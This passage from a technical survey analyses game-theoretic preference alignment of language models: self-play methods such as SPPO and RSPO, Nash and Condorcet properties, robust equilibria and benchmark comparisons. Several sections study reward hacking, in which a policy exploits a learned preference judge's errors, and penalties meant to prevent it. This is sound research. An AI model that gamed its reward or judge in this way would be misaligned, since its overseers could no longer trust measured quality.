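To measure over-optimization, researchers need a judge that the policy can't train on. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) uses a pairwise model with 11 billion parameters in place of the true raters. This model relabels a data set of summaries, and policies with 110 million parameters train on the new labels. The same model can then evaluate the policies, because its preferences are treated as the ground truth.

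*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) uses such a "golden" judge to plot win rate against KL divergence from the starting policy. As the divergence grows, the win rate rises and then falls in both offline and online training. At the same divergence, online training generally reaches a higher win rate. But these policies were trained against a learned reward model or on a fixed data set, so the curves don't show what happens in self-play against a learned pairwise judge.

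The closest evidence for self-play comes from *RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), which reran SPPO on Mistral-7B for nine rounds instead of the usual three. The win rates are again from AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Round | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.4% | 24.0% | 1,802 |
| 3 | 29.2% | 29.8% | 2,051 |
| 5 | 27.9% | 30.1% | 2,301 |
| 6 | 28.0% | 31.0% | 2,435 |
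| 7 | 25.5% | 28.3% | 2,471 |
| 8 | 22.9% | 28.3% | 2,691 |
| 9 | 24.5% | 28.6% | 3,402 |

The length-controlled rate peaks in round 3, while the raw rate keeps rising until round 6. For those three rounds, longer answers apparently made up for a decline in quality, although a one-point drop is within sampling error. The six-point drop by round 8 exceeds sampling error. By round 9, answers are almost 90% longer than in round 1.

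Tang and colleagues hypothesize that over-optimization caused the decline. They split the prompts into three portions and used one per round, so nine rounds presumably reused prompts, and overfitting to those prompts could have contributed. Rising win rates under PairRM during the decline would be stronger evidence of over-optimization.

### Regularized self-play

Tang and colleagues' method, Regularized Self-Play Policy Optimization (RSPO), adds a penalty $\lambda R(\pi, \mu)$ to the SPPO loss, where $R$ measures the distance of the policy $\pi$ from the reference policy $\mu$. For $R$, they tried the usual reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu)$; forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi)$; and the $\chi^2$ divergence. Forward KL mainly penalizes a policy for no longer giving responses that the reference gives often. The table shows results after three rounds.

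| Model | Penalty | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | none (SPPO) | 28.5% | 2,163 |
| | forward and reverse KL | 35.4% | 2,286 |
| Llama-3-8B | none (SPPO) | 38.8% | 2,066 |
| | reverse KL | 43.7% | 2,504 |
| | forward KL ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 36.6% | 1,948 |
| Gemma-2-2B | none (SPPO) | 50.5% | 2,471 |
| | reverse KL | 51.8% | 2,443 |

The gains for Mistral and Llama are well beyond sampling error, but Gemma's is not. On Mistral, reverse KL alone reached 34.2% and $\chi^2$ reached 30.0%. Tang and colleagues tuned the type and strength of the penalty but ran SPPO with its default settings, so the comparison favors RSPO.

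They also measured diversity by Self-BLEU, which is lower when a model's answers to the same prompt share fewer word sequences. They sampled 16 answers per prompt and used the first 200 tokens of each. For Mistral after three rounds, the score was 0.758 with SPPO, 0.739 with $\chi^2$, 0.714 with both KL penalties and 0.691 with reverse KL alone. The score rose slightly from round to round with SPPO and fell with the penalties.

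These results support adding a penalty, but the penalty probably doesn't work by preventing exploitation of the judge. PairRM preferred the regularized Mistral policy to the SPPO policy 57% of the time on held-out prompts. If SPPO had been exploiting PairRM's errors by round 3, it should have beaten the regularized policy under PairRM. The penalty seems to have improved optimization at that stage.

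The length figures also fit poorly with the idea of restraint. Reverse KL made Llama's answers about 20% longer than SPPO did, and on Mistral a stronger reverse KL penalty produced longer answers. The penalty is also very weak in theory. If RSPO kept SPPO's default step size of $\eta = 1{,}000$, the tuned strength of $\lambda = 0.5$ corresponds to a $\tau$ of about 0.0005. At that setting, the penalty offsets a win rate of 0.8 only once a response is $e^{600}$ times as likely as it is under the reference model.

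Tang and colleagues illustrate the intended mechanism with a small numerical game in which the learned payoffs are wrong. They place the reference policy and the wrong equilibrium on opposite sides of the true equilibrium, so pulling the policy back toward the reference stops it near the true equilibrium. This wouldn't help if the reference were on the same side as the wrong equilibrium.

### Do comparisons prevent reward hacking?

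A preference model, like a scalar reward model, is a learned proxy, and a policy can exploit it, as the policy that always answers D does. But papers on game-theoretic methods sometimes present reward hacking as a problem of scalar rewards. For example, *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) warns that condensing preferences into one number could result in reward hacking, and proposes computing an equilibrium over a set of sampled responses instead.

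A preference model can be easier to exploit than a reward model. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) considers $K$ responses whose true preferences fit a reward model, with $n$ annotations for every pair. An unrestricted preference model estimates each pair from only that pair's $n$ annotations. A reward model pools information from all $K-1$ comparisons that involve a response, so the upper bound on its largest error is smaller by a factor of order $\sqrt{K}$, or about four with 16 responses.

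The comparison is between upper bounds, and it assumes the case that suits the reward model best. A neural preference model also learns from related pairs, so the real difference is probably smaller. If preferences are cyclic, the preference model can do better, because more data doesn't remove a reward model's misfit, which is 0.3 on every pair in the running example. The preference model is therefore the better choice when the cyclic part of the preferences is larger than its extra estimation error.

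### Penalties and pessimism

In the earlier example, D's win rate under the learned model is always 0.1 above that of a usual response. With a KL penalty, the equilibrium therefore multiplies D's odds by $e^{0.1/\tau}$. D's share rises from 0.1% to only 0.27% at $\tau = 0.1$, but to 96% at $\tau = 0.01$. KL regularization protects against errors on rare responses only if $\tau$ is large enough relative to the error, but a large $\tau$ also limits real improvement.

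A $\chi^2$ penalty of $\frac{\tau}{2}\sum_y \mu(y)\big(\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)} - 1\big)^2$ is stricter, because its derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ grows with the probability ratio rather than its logarithm. At $\tau = 0.01$ it would limit D to 1.1%. No response can become more than $1 + 1/\tau$ times (here 101 times) as likely as under the reference, so an excellent answer that the reference almost never gives also stays rare. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses the $\chi^2$ divergence to counter over-optimization and extends the approach to general preference models, but it addresses training on a fixed data set.

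A more targeted defence is to discount the preference model's predicted wins when those predictions are uncertain. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) proposes two algorithms that do this, P3O and PRPO, and proves that their objectives are robust to over-optimization.

One could estimate the uncertainty by training several preference models and using the lowest prediction, but this breaks antisymmetry. If three models give $y$ a 70%, 60% and 40% chance against $y'$, the lowest predictions are 40% for $y$ and 30% for $y'$. These add up to 70% instead of 100%, so the argument for self-play with a single learner no longer holds. Averaging the three models preserves antisymmetry but doesn't remove errors they share.

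### Equilibria for uncertain preferences

Ahmed and colleagues build the uncertainty into the game. Their policy maximizes its payoff against the worst combination of an opponent and a preference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\pi'}\; \min_{P \in \mathcal P}\; P_\tau(\pi \succ \pi').$$

The set $\mathcal P$ contains every antisymmetric preference model for which the KL divergence between the altered and the learned preference probability, summed over all pairs of responses, is within a budget $\rho$. Turning a 52% preference into a tie adds 0.0008 to this sum, while doing the same to a 75% preference adds 0.14. The adversary therefore reverses narrow preferences first.

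Solving this problem exactly is hard, so Ahmed and colleagues replace it with a game of four players: the policy, its opponent, the preference model and a multiplier that penalizes exceeding the budget. They update all four by optimistic mirror descent and prove that the average policy comes close to the best worst-case value. But unless an extra condition holds, the guarantee allows a shortfall of at least $\rho/(4\tau)$. That is 1, the full range of a win rate, when $\rho = 0.2$ and $\tau = 0.05$. They state that their experiments don't verify the guarantees.

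The simplest experiment by Ahmed and colleagues uses 60 small games, each a cycle of three responses with one narrow margin and two wide ones. With a budget of 0.2, the ordinary equilibrium policy's worst-case value is 0.032 below the best possible, while the robust policy's is only 0.0014 below. Robust training can hurt if the learned model is nearly right. Policies trained for a budget of 0.4 did worse than the ordinary policy in all 60 games when the actual budget was 0.05. Ahmed and colleagues say the adversary can't overcome the wide margins, but by their own formula it can reduce the narrower of the two from 75% to 50% within a budget of 0.2.

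In the second experiment, policies choose among eight continuations of film reviews, and three artificial groups of annotators supply the preferences. Ahmed and colleagues vary the groups' weights at random and count how often the robust policy beats the ordinary one. The robust policy wins for 77% to 99% of the weightings, depending on the settings, but a win of 50.1% counts as much as one of 90%. The share is highest for weightings near the original and falls as the training budget grows. Protection against larger errors should produce the opposite pattern, so the advantage may have another cause.

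The third experiment trains a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using preferences from PairRM. Three language models not used in training then compare its summaries with those of a policy trained by Nash-MD-PG on 1,000 posts.

| Training budget | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | Gemma-4 | Nemotron-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70.8% | 57.7% | 49.2% |
| 0.05 | 62.5% | 61.5% | 73.2% |

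The robust policy wins five of the six comparisons and ties the sixth. This is better evidence than a test with PairRM would be, because a policy that merely exploited PairRM should lose its advantage with independent judges. But a larger budget raises the win rate by 24 points with one judge and lowers it by 8 with another, which suggests large differences between training runs. The robust method also trains a separate opponent, which Nash-MD-PG does not, so part of the gain may come from the stronger opponent rather than from accounting for uncertainty about preferences.

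## Mixed equilibria and the diversity of outputs

A Nash policy can divide its probability among several responses, and a language model can carry out such a mixture by sampling, so users who ask the same question can get different answers. Munos and colleagues count this among the advantages of the preference game, because reward maximization would give everyone the same answer. But the equilibrium is mixed only when no single response beats all the others, and its probabilities need not match the share of the population that prefers each response.

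### Three groups with different tastes

Munos and colleagues illustrate the advantage with three responses and three types of people. Each type has a firm preference within one pair of responses and is indifferent within the other two.

| Type | Share of people | Firm preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1/3 - \varepsilon$ | $y_2$ over $y_1$ |
| 2 | $1/3 + \varepsilon/2$ | $y_1$ over $y_3$ |
| 3 | $1/3 + \varepsilon/2$ | $y_3$ over $y_2$ |

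Averaged over people, $y_2$ beats $y_1$ with probability $2/3 - \varepsilon/2$, while $y_1$ beats $y_3$ and $y_3$ beats $y_2$ with probability $2/3 + \varepsilon/4$. This is a cycle, so each response's weight is proportional to the margin in the contest between the other two. The Nash policy is therefore

$$\pi^* = \big(\tfrac13 + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2},\; \tfrac13 + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2},\; \tfrac13 - \varepsilon\big)$$

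for any $\varepsilon$ between $-1/3$ and $1/3$.

A Bradley-Terry reward model fit to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair ranks the responses by the sum of their win rates against the other two. These sums are $1 + 3\varepsilon/4$ for $y_1$, $1 - 3\varepsilon/4$ for $y_2$, and 1 for $y_3$, so $y_1$ scores highest if $\varepsilon$ is positive and $y_2$ scores highest if it is negative. If type 1 grows from 33.2% to 33.4% of the population, the reward-maximizing policy switches from always answering $y_1$ to always answering $y_2$, while the Nash policy's shares change by at most 0.2 percentage points.

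A KL penalty would smooth this jump too. For small $\varepsilon$, the fitted scores of $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ are about $\varepsilon$, $-\varepsilon$ and 0. With a uniform reference, $\tau = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the RLHF policy assigns them probabilities of 40%, 27% and 33%. The policy becomes nearly deterministic only when $\tau$ is far smaller than $\varepsilon$.

Munos and colleagues consider the Nash policy better aligned with the diversity of preferences, since each response is the favorite of one type. But the probabilities don't match the sizes of the groups. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, type 3 makes up 38% of the population, but its favorite, $y_3$, gets only 23% of the probability. Type 1 makes up 23%, and its favorite, $y_2$, gets 38%. The probability of $y_3$ equals type 1's share of the population because only type 1 gives $y_2$ its margin over $y_1$. The equilibrium probabilities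 leave no opponent an advantage, which doesn't require representing each group in proportion to its size.

### When one response beats all the others

Liu and colleagues showed that if no pair of responses is exactly tied, the game without a KL penalty has a deterministic Nash policy if and only if there is a Condorcet winner. Otherwise, every equilibrium is mixed. When there is a Condorcet winner, always giving it is the unique Nash policy, as Dudík and colleagues noted. Conversely, a policy that always gives the same response can be a Nash policy only if no other response beats that one, which makes it a Condorcet winner when there are no ties.

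A mixed Nash policy must use at least three responses, because the better of two would beat a mixture of both. A cycle among some of the responses isn't enough to cause mixing. Liu and colleagues give an example in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$, $y_2$ beats $y_3$ and $y_3$ beats $y_1$, but $y_4$ beats all three, 53%, 52% and 51% of the time, respectively, so the Nash policy always answers $y_4$.

When there are only two possible answers, the Nash policy always gives the one that most people prefer, even if the split is 51% to 49%. Reward maximization without a penalty would do the same.

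The pressure to collapse to one answer is weak in such a case. A policy that gives both answers equally often loses to the best opponent only 50.5% of the time. With the multiplicative-weights update at $\eta = 1$, the odds of the majority's answer grow by a factor of $e^{0.01}$ per round, so its probability takes about 460 rounds to rise from 50% to 99%. A trained model may therefore give both answers only because training stopped early.

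Liu and colleagues argue that Condorcet winners are rare when there are many responses. They assume that a fixed panel of $m \ge 3$ labelers ranks $n$ responses under the Luce model with bounded weights. For odd $m$, the chance of a Condorcet winner shrinks like $n^{-(m-1)/(m+1)}$, or $1/\sqrt{n}$ with three labelers, up to logarithmic factors. They conclude that Nash learning is likely to preserve minority preferences without explicit regularization.

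As with their theorem on cycles, the result depends on the small panel. Suppose one response has nine times the weight of each of its 100 rivals. Then 90% of the population prefers it to any given rival, so it is the Condorcet winner. In a panel of three, each rival has a 2.8% chance of winning at least two votes against it, so on average 2.8 of the 100 rivals beat it. The panel's preferences may then produce a mixed equilibrium, even though the equilibrium would be deterministic under an accurate model of the population's preferences.

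### Which responses share the probability

Even without a Condorcet winner, a Nash policy gives no probability to responses outside the Smith set, the smallest nonempty set whose members all beat every response outside it. This property is called Smith consistency. In the running example, the Smith set contains A, B and C, and if we add a response D that loses to all three, D stays outside. If a policy sometimes gave responses from outside the set, an opponent could copy the policy but leave those responses out. The opponent would tie against the part it copied and win more than half the time against the rest, so the original policy would not be a Nash policy.

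Even a popular response can be excluded. Suppose 40% of people rank X over Y over Z, 35% rank Y over Z over X, and 25% rank Z over Y over X. X is the most common first choice, but it loses to both alternatives 60% to 40%. The Nash policy always answers Y because a majority prefers Y to each of the others.

*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu et al., 2025) examines whether other payoffs preserve these properties. It replaces the win probability $t$ with a function $\Psi(t)$ and derives the exact conditions for preserving them. The last two rows assume that $\Psi$ is continuous at one half. All three properties also require $\Psi(t) < \Psi(\tfrac12)$ for every $t$ below one half.

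| Property | Further condition on $\Psi$ |
|---|---|
| Always gives the Condorcet winner if there is one | $\Psi(t) \ge \Psi(\tfrac12)$ for $t > \tfrac12$ |
| Also mixes if there is none | $\Psi(t) + \Psi(1-t) \ge 2\Psi(\tfrac12)$ |
| Gives only responses in the Smith set | $\Psi(t) + \Psi(1-t) = 2\Psi(\tfrac12)$ |

The conditions also apply to errors in a preference model, if we treat its output as a distorted version of the true probability. A model that picks the right winner in every pair still leads to the Condorcet winner, even if its probabilities are inaccurate, provided that it gives a response a probability of one half of beating itself. Smith consistency also requires antisymmetry.

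These properties do not determine the exact shares. In the running example, using the plain win rate as the payoff gives A, B and C shares of 0.333, 0.222 and 0.444. Using the log-odds $\log\frac{t}{1-t}$, which also satisfies every condition in the table, gives 0.313, 0.191 and 0.496. The mixture therefore depends partly on which payoff the designer chooses, which is another reason not to read its shares as levels of public support.

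### Matching the population exactly

One could instead want the policy to give each answer as often as people favor it. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with scores $r$, the preference-matching policy is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(y')}}.$$

If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other, a preference-matching policy gives the first answer 51% of the time and the second 49% of the time. If people's rankings follow the Luce model, the policy gives each response as often as people rank it first.

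The ordinary preference game can't produce this policy, because Bradley-Terry preferences have a Condorcet winner unless the top scores are tied. Shi and colleagues prove a more general impossibility for payoffs that equal a fixed constant whenever both players give the same response and otherwise depend smoothly on the ratio $\pi^*(y)/\pi^*(y')$. No such payoff makes $\pi^*$ the unique Nash policy for every possible target. The ratio is a natural choice because a Bradley-Terry comparison determines this ratio and nothing more about the target.

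The proof requires that the payoff not depend on the number of possible responses $n$. If the payoff can depend on $n$, one solution is to give the player $n - 1$ for matching the opponent's response and $-\pi^*(y')/\pi^*(y)$ otherwise. However, this game rewards the player for agreeing with its opponent rather than for giving a better answer, and $n$ is extremely large for text.

The impossibility result applies to games without a KL penalty. With a uniform reference policy and $\tau = 1$, ordinary RLHF gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, which is exactly the matching policy. In the preference game, $\tau = 1/4$ comes close to this policy when the margins are small, because differences in win rate are then about a quarter of the differences in score. If the population splits 51–49 between two responses, the model gives the preferred one a probability of 51.0%, but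 if the split is 90–10, it gives it only 83%. In practice the reference policy is a trained language model, which is far from uniform, so neither setting would match the population's preferences.

Exact matching isn't always desirable either. If 10% of raters prefer a wrong answer to a factual question, a matching policy gives that answer 10% of the time. Matching is also sensitive to duplicate responses. If raters split 60–40 between two answers, adding an exact copy of the majority's answer raises the two copies' combined share to 75%, whereas a maximal lottery leaves the other responses' shares unchanged.

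### Offering several responses

A model can serve more people if it writes several responses and lets the user choose. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) prove that for every $k$ there is a policy whose $k$ independent samples win at least $k/(k+1)$ of the time against any single response. The guarantee is 67% for two samples, 75% for three and 90% for nine, and no method can guarantee more in general. The theorem covers populations in which each user ranks the possible responses, and some in which choices are partly random.

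Sampling the Nash policy several times doesn't achieve this. When users split 51–49 between two answers, all $k$ samples are the majority's answer, and an opponent who offers the minority's answer still wins 49% of the time. Cai and Zheng show that for any small $\delta$, there are preferences for which the Nash policy's guaranteed win rate is at most $\tfrac12 + \delta$, however many samples the user sees.

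Their solution is a game with $k + 1$ players. Each player gives one response, and the player's payoff is the probability that a random user prefers that response to all the others. The game has an equilibrium in which all players use the same policy. By symmetry, each wins at most $1/(k+1)$ of the time, and no player could win more by switching policies. So any response beats all of $k$ samples from the equilibrium policy at most $1/(k+1)$ of the time.

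When $k = 2$, the population is split between two answers, and identical responses share a win equally, the equilibrium depends on the share $s$ of users who prefer the majority's answer. If $s$ is between one half and two thirds, the policy gives that answer with probability $3s - 1$. With a 51–49 split, it gives the majority's answer 53% of the time and the minority's answer 47% of the time, close to the minority's 49% support. If the majority reaches two thirds, the policy again gives only the majority's answer, and the minority's answer would need a larger $k$ to appear.

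When the user sees only one sample from a policy built for $k$ samples, the guaranteed win rate falls to $1/(k+1)$. The actual drop can be much smaller. In the 51–49 example, one sample from the $k = 2$ policy still wins 49.5% of the time against its best opponent.

Training such a policy is harder than solving the two-player game. Cai and Zheng note that for $k > 1$, self-play with no-regret learners is not guaranteed in general to reach an equilibrium. They show that if gradient ascent in self-play converges to a policy, it is an equilibrium for all players to use that policy. The earlier multiplayer method MNPO avoids the difficulty by averaging pairwise win rates, but the ordinary Nash policy is already an equilibrium of that game, so MNPO offers no better guarantee for several samples.

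### KL penalties and decoding temperature

A trained model's answers can vary because the equilibrium itself is mixed or because the KL penalty keeps the policy near a varied reference. The penalty has this effect even when a Condorcet winner exists. In the 51–49 split, the minority's answer keeps some probability only because the reference policy gave it some. With a uniform reference, the regularized equilibrium gives the majority's answer odds of $e^{0.01/\tau}$, which is a share of 52.5% at $\tau = 0.1$, 73% at $\tau = 0.01$ and over 99.99% at $\tau = 0.001$.

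Most variation in wording probably comes from the penalty too, because without it the Nash policy usually drops the slightly worse of two paraphrases.

Developers often sample at a temperature below 1, which makes likely tokens even more likely. A temperature $T$ applied to whole responses raises each response's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results. At a temperature of zero, called greedy decoding, the model always gives the most probable response. The table shows the effect with a uniform reference.

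| Equilibrium | Temperature | Shares | Best opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51–49 split, $\tau = 0.01$ | 1 | 73%, 27% | 50.3% |
| | 0.5 | 88%, 12% | 50.1% |
| | 0 | 100%, 0% | 50% |
| Running example, no penalty | 1 | A 33%, B 22%, C 44% | 50% |
| | 0.5 | A 31%, B 14%, C 55% | 54.1% (B) |
| | 0 | C 100% | 80% (B) |
| Running example, $\tau = 0.1$ | 1 | A 39%, B 23%, C 38% | 51.3% (A) |
| | 0.5 | A 44%, B 14%, C 42% | 54.4% (C) |
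| | 0 | A 100% | 70% (C) |

In the 51–49 case, a low temperature removes the variety that came from the penalty and moves the policy toward the Nash policy of the original game. In the running example, it removes variety that the equilibrium's guarantee depends on. Greedy decoding turns the exact Nash policy into one that always answers C and loses to B 80% of the time, which is worse than the reward-maximizing policy, which always answers A and loses to C 70% of the time. A developer who wants the guarantee should therefore sample at the temperature used in training.

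Real decoders apply the temperature to one token at a time, which changes the probabilities of whole responses somewhat differently than applying it to whole responses would. For example, greedy decoding can miss a model's most common answer if the model words that answer in many ways.

### Computing the mixture for each prompt

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* leaves the model unchanged and computes a mixture for every prompt. Its main method, Best-of-Nash, works as follows:

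1. Sample $N$ responses from the base model.
2. Ask the preference model about every pair.
3. Find the mixture of these responses whose lowest win rate against any of them is as high as possible. This is a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem.
4. Draw the answer from the mixture.

Step 2 takes $N(N-1)/2$ comparisons, or 2,016 for the $N = 64$ used in the main experiments. The system has to generate and compare 64 responses for each new prompt, while a trained model generates one. Nash Mirror Descent replaces the linear program with a form of optimistic mirror descent, which speeds up the calculation after the comparisons but needs just as many of them.

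The paper proves that Best-of-Nash has a duality gap of at most $3\varepsilon C$ in the game over all responses, where $\varepsilon$ is the preference model's typical error on pairs from the base model and $C$ is one over the probability of the base model's rarest response. $C$ is at least the number of possible responses, and the theorem requires the number of samples $N$ to be larger still, so the guarantee can't apply to 64 samples of text.

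In the experiments, DeepSeek-V4-Flash compared the selected answers with reference answers on 100 prompts per data set. The table also includes a simpler method that picks the response with the highest average win rate among the same 64.

| Method | TL;DR | HelpSteer2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 62.9% | 44.1% | 23.9% |
| Highest average win rate | 72.5% | 67.9% | 45.7% |
| Best-of-Nash | 73.5% | 68.8% | 48.8% |

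Both methods improve greatly on the base model, but the differences between them are small for a test of 100 prompts. In a separate test on HelpSteer2 with 128 samples, Best-of-Nash reached 68.0%, while picking the response that a comparable reward model scored highest reached 64.0%.

The paper also compares Best-of-Nash with Nash-MD-PG training, using a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. The base model won 34.2% of the time, the trained model 41.5% and Best-of-Nash 50.5%. The trained model was trained for only one pass over the data and wrote a single response per prompt, so the comparison doesn't show which method works better with the same amount of computing.

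In 73.8% of the sets of 64 candidates examined in the paper, the response with the highest average win rate also beat each of the other 63. In those sets the equilibrium is deterministic and both methods pick the same response, which explains the near-tie with the simpler method. At most about a quarter of the sets had a mixed equilibrium. Users may still see different answers when they repeat a prompt, because the system draws new candidates each time, but that variety comes from the base model.

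Direct measurements of output diversity provide little evidence about the equilibrium. Tang and colleagues' Self-BLEU scores, for instance, measure only shared word sequences, so a model can score as diverse by phrasing one opinion in 16 ways, even though every user receives the same opinion. To test for the equilibrium, researchers would need prompts on which the judge's preferences are known to be cyclic. They would then compare how often the model takes each position with the probability the Nash policy assigns to it.

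## Measured results against reward-based training

A fair test of the preference game would train one policy on win rates from pairwise comparisons and another on scores from a reward model, with everything else equal. Both runs would start from the same model and use the same prompts and comparisons, and equally fresh samples from the policy. The experimenters would spend the same effort tuning each run, and a judge not used in training would compare the results.

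Tuning matters because the differences between methods are often small. Tsai and colleagues tried two learning rates for every method, and the choice changed win rates against an older GPT-4 model by 5 to 10 points. Many papers on game-theoretic methods report smaller gains than that over their baselines.

### Robot control with and without a reward model

Swamy and colleagues ran experiments that vary only the source of the reward. Their algorithm, SPO (not the same as SPPO), sets the reward for a simulated robot's attempt to its win rate against a queue of recent attempts. The baseline takes its reward from a Bradley-Terry model that is updated on new comparisons throughout the run. Both use the same policy-optimization algorithm and policy networks of the same size, and both can obtain new comparisons at any time. The baseline is stronger than ordinary RLHF, where the reward model is fixed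 before the policy trains. When they froze the baseline's reward model partway through training, performance fell consistently.

The first test has three options and three groups of raters. Each group ranks the options consistently, but the combined preferences form a cycle. With so few options, Swamy and colleagues could compute the exact Nash policy, and SPO came very close to it for a range of group sizes. The baseline typically ended up choosing one option almost every time.

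The baseline may have settled on one option, rather than cycling, because it learns from a buffer that includes old attempts, so its scores respond slowly when the policy changes. Cycling happens when trainers refit the reward model to each new policy's responses. Swamy and colleagues suggest that reward-based methods with frequent updates may reach the Nash policy on average.

In a second cyclic test, a simulated four-legged robot walks on a plane, and the comparison depends on where it stops. A stopping point loses to any point in the 45-degree sector just ahead of it, and within a sector the point farther from the center wins. By symmetry, the Nash policy should choose all directions equally often and stop far from the center. During training, the robot's stopping points moved around the center in full circles, which matches the Nash policy only when averaged over the run. A policy saved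 at any one moment seems to favor one direction, and an opponent could beat it by stopping slightly ahead.

When a true reward determined every comparison, which is the case that suits a reward model best, SPO matched or outperformed the baseline. Noisy labels favored the reward model. Swamy and colleagues reversed each verdict with a fixed probability $\varepsilon$, and SPO did about as well as the baseline on some tasks and noticeably worse on others. The noise turns a win rate $p$ into

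$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = p + \varepsilon\,(1-2p).$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, win rates of 0.7 and 0.5 become 0.62 and 0.5. The order stays the same, but the difference shrinks by 40%, and detecting it takes roughly 2.8 times as many comparisons. A reward model averages out some of this noise because it learns from many attempts at once, while SPO uses the comparison results directly. A learned preference model would also average out some noise, and Swamy and colleagues suggest testing whether one closes the gap between SPO and reward-based training.

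In the last test, the robot had to collect as much reward as possible while keeping the reward from the final quarter of the attempt below a limit $r_{\max}$. A robot that obeyed the limit in every quarter could collect at most $4\,r_{\max}$. SPO consistently exceeded that total, which requires collecting more early on and then holding back. The baseline often struggled to do this. Its reward model adds up separate rewards for each step, so it can't directly represent a limit on the end of an attempt. A language model's reward model scores the whole response, so this result probably doesn't carry over to language models.

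### Language models and the choice of baseline

For language models, the closest counterpart is Munos and colleagues' summarization experiment, where self-play roughly tied with RLHF. Nash-MD-PG beat RLOO in Pásztor and colleagues' experiment. ArenaRL beat GRPO trained on pointwise scores, although ArenaRL's judge was given more of each attempt.

Other studies use variants of DPO as their main baselines. For example, *Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compares them with Diff.-NPO, an adaptation of INPO for image generators. None of the main results in the following table includes PPO, RLOO or GRPO.

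| Method | Trained model | Source of preferences | Judge | Baselines in the main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic Preference Optimization | Gemma-2B, Llama-3-8B | Pairwise preference models | Cost models and GPT-4o; standard benchmarks | Starting model; run without self-play |
| MNPO | Gemma-2-9B | Reward model (ArmoRM) | GPT-5-mini | DPO, SimPO, SPPO, INPO |
| DNO, re-implemented | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B | Ratings by GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Supervised fine-tuning, offline and online DPO, SPPO |
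| Diff.-NPO | Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL | Average rank under five scoring models | The same five scoring models | Supervised fine-tuning, online DPO, two self-play methods |

Comparing against DPO tests something different from comparing against PPO. If DPO trains on a fixed data set, an online game-theoretic method may beat it only because it learns from fresh responses. If DPO also trains online, both methods usually learn from the same kind of winning and losing responses, and they differ in the loss and the reference model.

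Scores from different papers can't fill the gap. Tsai and colleagues cite length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 of 42.6% for INPO, which used a Llama-3-8B model and an open-weight preference model, and 44.7% for SimPO, a variant of DPO with no opponent and no reference model. But SimPO started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while INPO started from a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning. Even the same method can get very different scores across papers. After three rounds on Llama-3-8B, SPPO's length-controlled win rate is 38.8% in *RSPO* and 44.8% in *S-SPPO*.

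### MNPO against four other losses

Wu and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B with each of five losses and tested the models in the same way. The second-to-last column gives the average over seven benchmarks of instruction following, knowledge and common sense, and the last column gives the average over four benchmarks of mathematics and programming.

| Loss | AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-controlled) | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | Knowledge and common sense | Mathematics and code |
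|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.2% | 45.0% | 6.49 | 70.3 | 46.6 |
| DPO | 54.4% | 45.6% | 6.87 | 70.7 | 46.9 |
| SimPO | 55.2% | 45.0% | 6.87 | 69.6 | 45.8 |
| SPPO | 56.0% | 43.9% | 6.86 | 70.2 | 47.3 |
| INPO | 56.1% | 48.0% | 6.95 | 70.3 | 47.1 |
| MNPO | 57.3% | 52.3% | 7.03 | 71.1 | 48.1 |

The four older losses are within 1.8 points of one another on AlpacaEval, which is about one standard error of a single win rate. AlpacaEval therefore doesn't separate the two derived from the preference game, SPPO and INPO, from DPO and SimPO. On Arena-Hard, INPO is ahead of DPO, but SPPO is behind both DPO and the starting model.

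Wu and colleagues emphasize that MNPO is the only method to score above zero on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. Its score of 3.33% corresponds to one solved problem. Without that problem, MNPO's average for mathematics and code would be 47.27, slightly below SPPO's 47.33. About 90% of its gain over the starting model on the other seven benchmarks comes from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The reported percentages fit the 198-question version, on which MNPO answered ten more questions correctly than the starting model. The results suggest that MNPO didn't harm these abilities, but they don't establish that it improved them.

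The two main benchmarks also rank models differently. The untrained Gemma model beats Llama-3.3-70B 50.2% to 29.4% on AlpacaEval but trails it 45.0% to 59.2% on Arena-Hard, although GPT-5-mini judged both. A gain of a few points on either benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a better model.

### Self-play against a fixed opponent

Wang and colleagues tested Magnetic Preference Optimization mainly on safety. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B in three rounds on prompts that invite harmful answers, and scored its responses with cost models, which assign lower numbers to safer text. They also had GPT-4o compare each trained model's responses with the starting model's. A control run used the same number of prompts without self-play.

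| Model | Cost, PKU-SafeRLHF | Cost, HH-Harmless | Wins, ties and losses against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.37 | 11.33 | – |
| Round 1 | −3.76 | 4.93 | 51.8%, 26.5%, 21.7% |
| Round 2 | −8.96 | −0.87 | 69.9%, 19.3%, 10.8% |
| Round 3 | −11.38 | −3.86 | 79.5%, 10.9%, 9.6% |
| No self-play | −4.18 | 6.41 | 30.1%, 54.2%, 15.7% |

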